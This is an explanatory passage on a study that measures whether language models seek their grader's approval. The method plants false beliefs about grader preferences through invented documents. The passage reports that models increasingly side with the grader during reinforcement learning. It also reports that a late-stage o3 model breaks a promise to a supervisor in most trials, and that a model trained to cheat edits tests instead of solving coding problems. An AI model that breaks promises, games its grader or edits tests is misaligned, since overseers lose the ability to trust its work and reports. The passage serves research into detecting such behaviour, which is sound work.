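### Changing what a model believes about its grader

We can't usually tell from a model's behaviour whether it pursues its task or its grader's approval, because both aims lead to the same behaviour when the grader is good. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that presented a false claim as true. The documents described what people or graders prefer, but never how an AI behaves.

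The researchers made two versions of each model. In one version's documents, the grader prefers one programming style and the users prefer the opposite, and in the other version's documents these preferences are reversed. This contrast is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. If R₁ is the rate at which the first version uses the style and R₂ is the rate for the second, the measure is

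Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users had a slightly positive Δ on three of four tests.

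They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At each stage they made 36 versions, covering three coding styles and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and, as a control, EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

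Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though it needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage, but multiplied them by almost 70 at the late stage. Before reading any of the documents, the late-stage model broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87 percent condition. It was therefore already dishonest, and believing that the grader rewards honesty removed most of that dishonesty.

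Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On short Python tasks, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted this version's style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the version trained to cheat and 2 for the original.

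These results are a problem for a simple version of Turner's view, in which a trained model has only habits and aims tied to its tasks. No reward during the experiment favoured single quotes over double quotes, yet the model changed its style to match its new belief about the grader. AIξ's actions also change without further training if we change what its model predicts about reward. Of the trained failures, this one is the closest to AIξ's in mechanism.

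But the experiment doesn't offer Turner's choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. A model that broke its promise also finished the task and didn't tamper with the reward signal. The tests also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both.

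The evidence comes from one training run, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some of the tests. The measurements also come from altered copies of the model, which might differ from the original in more than the intended belief. A direct test of Turner's claim would give such a model a chance to raise its recorded score without finishing the task. It would then compare how often the model does this with how often it finishes a task it believes nobody will grade.
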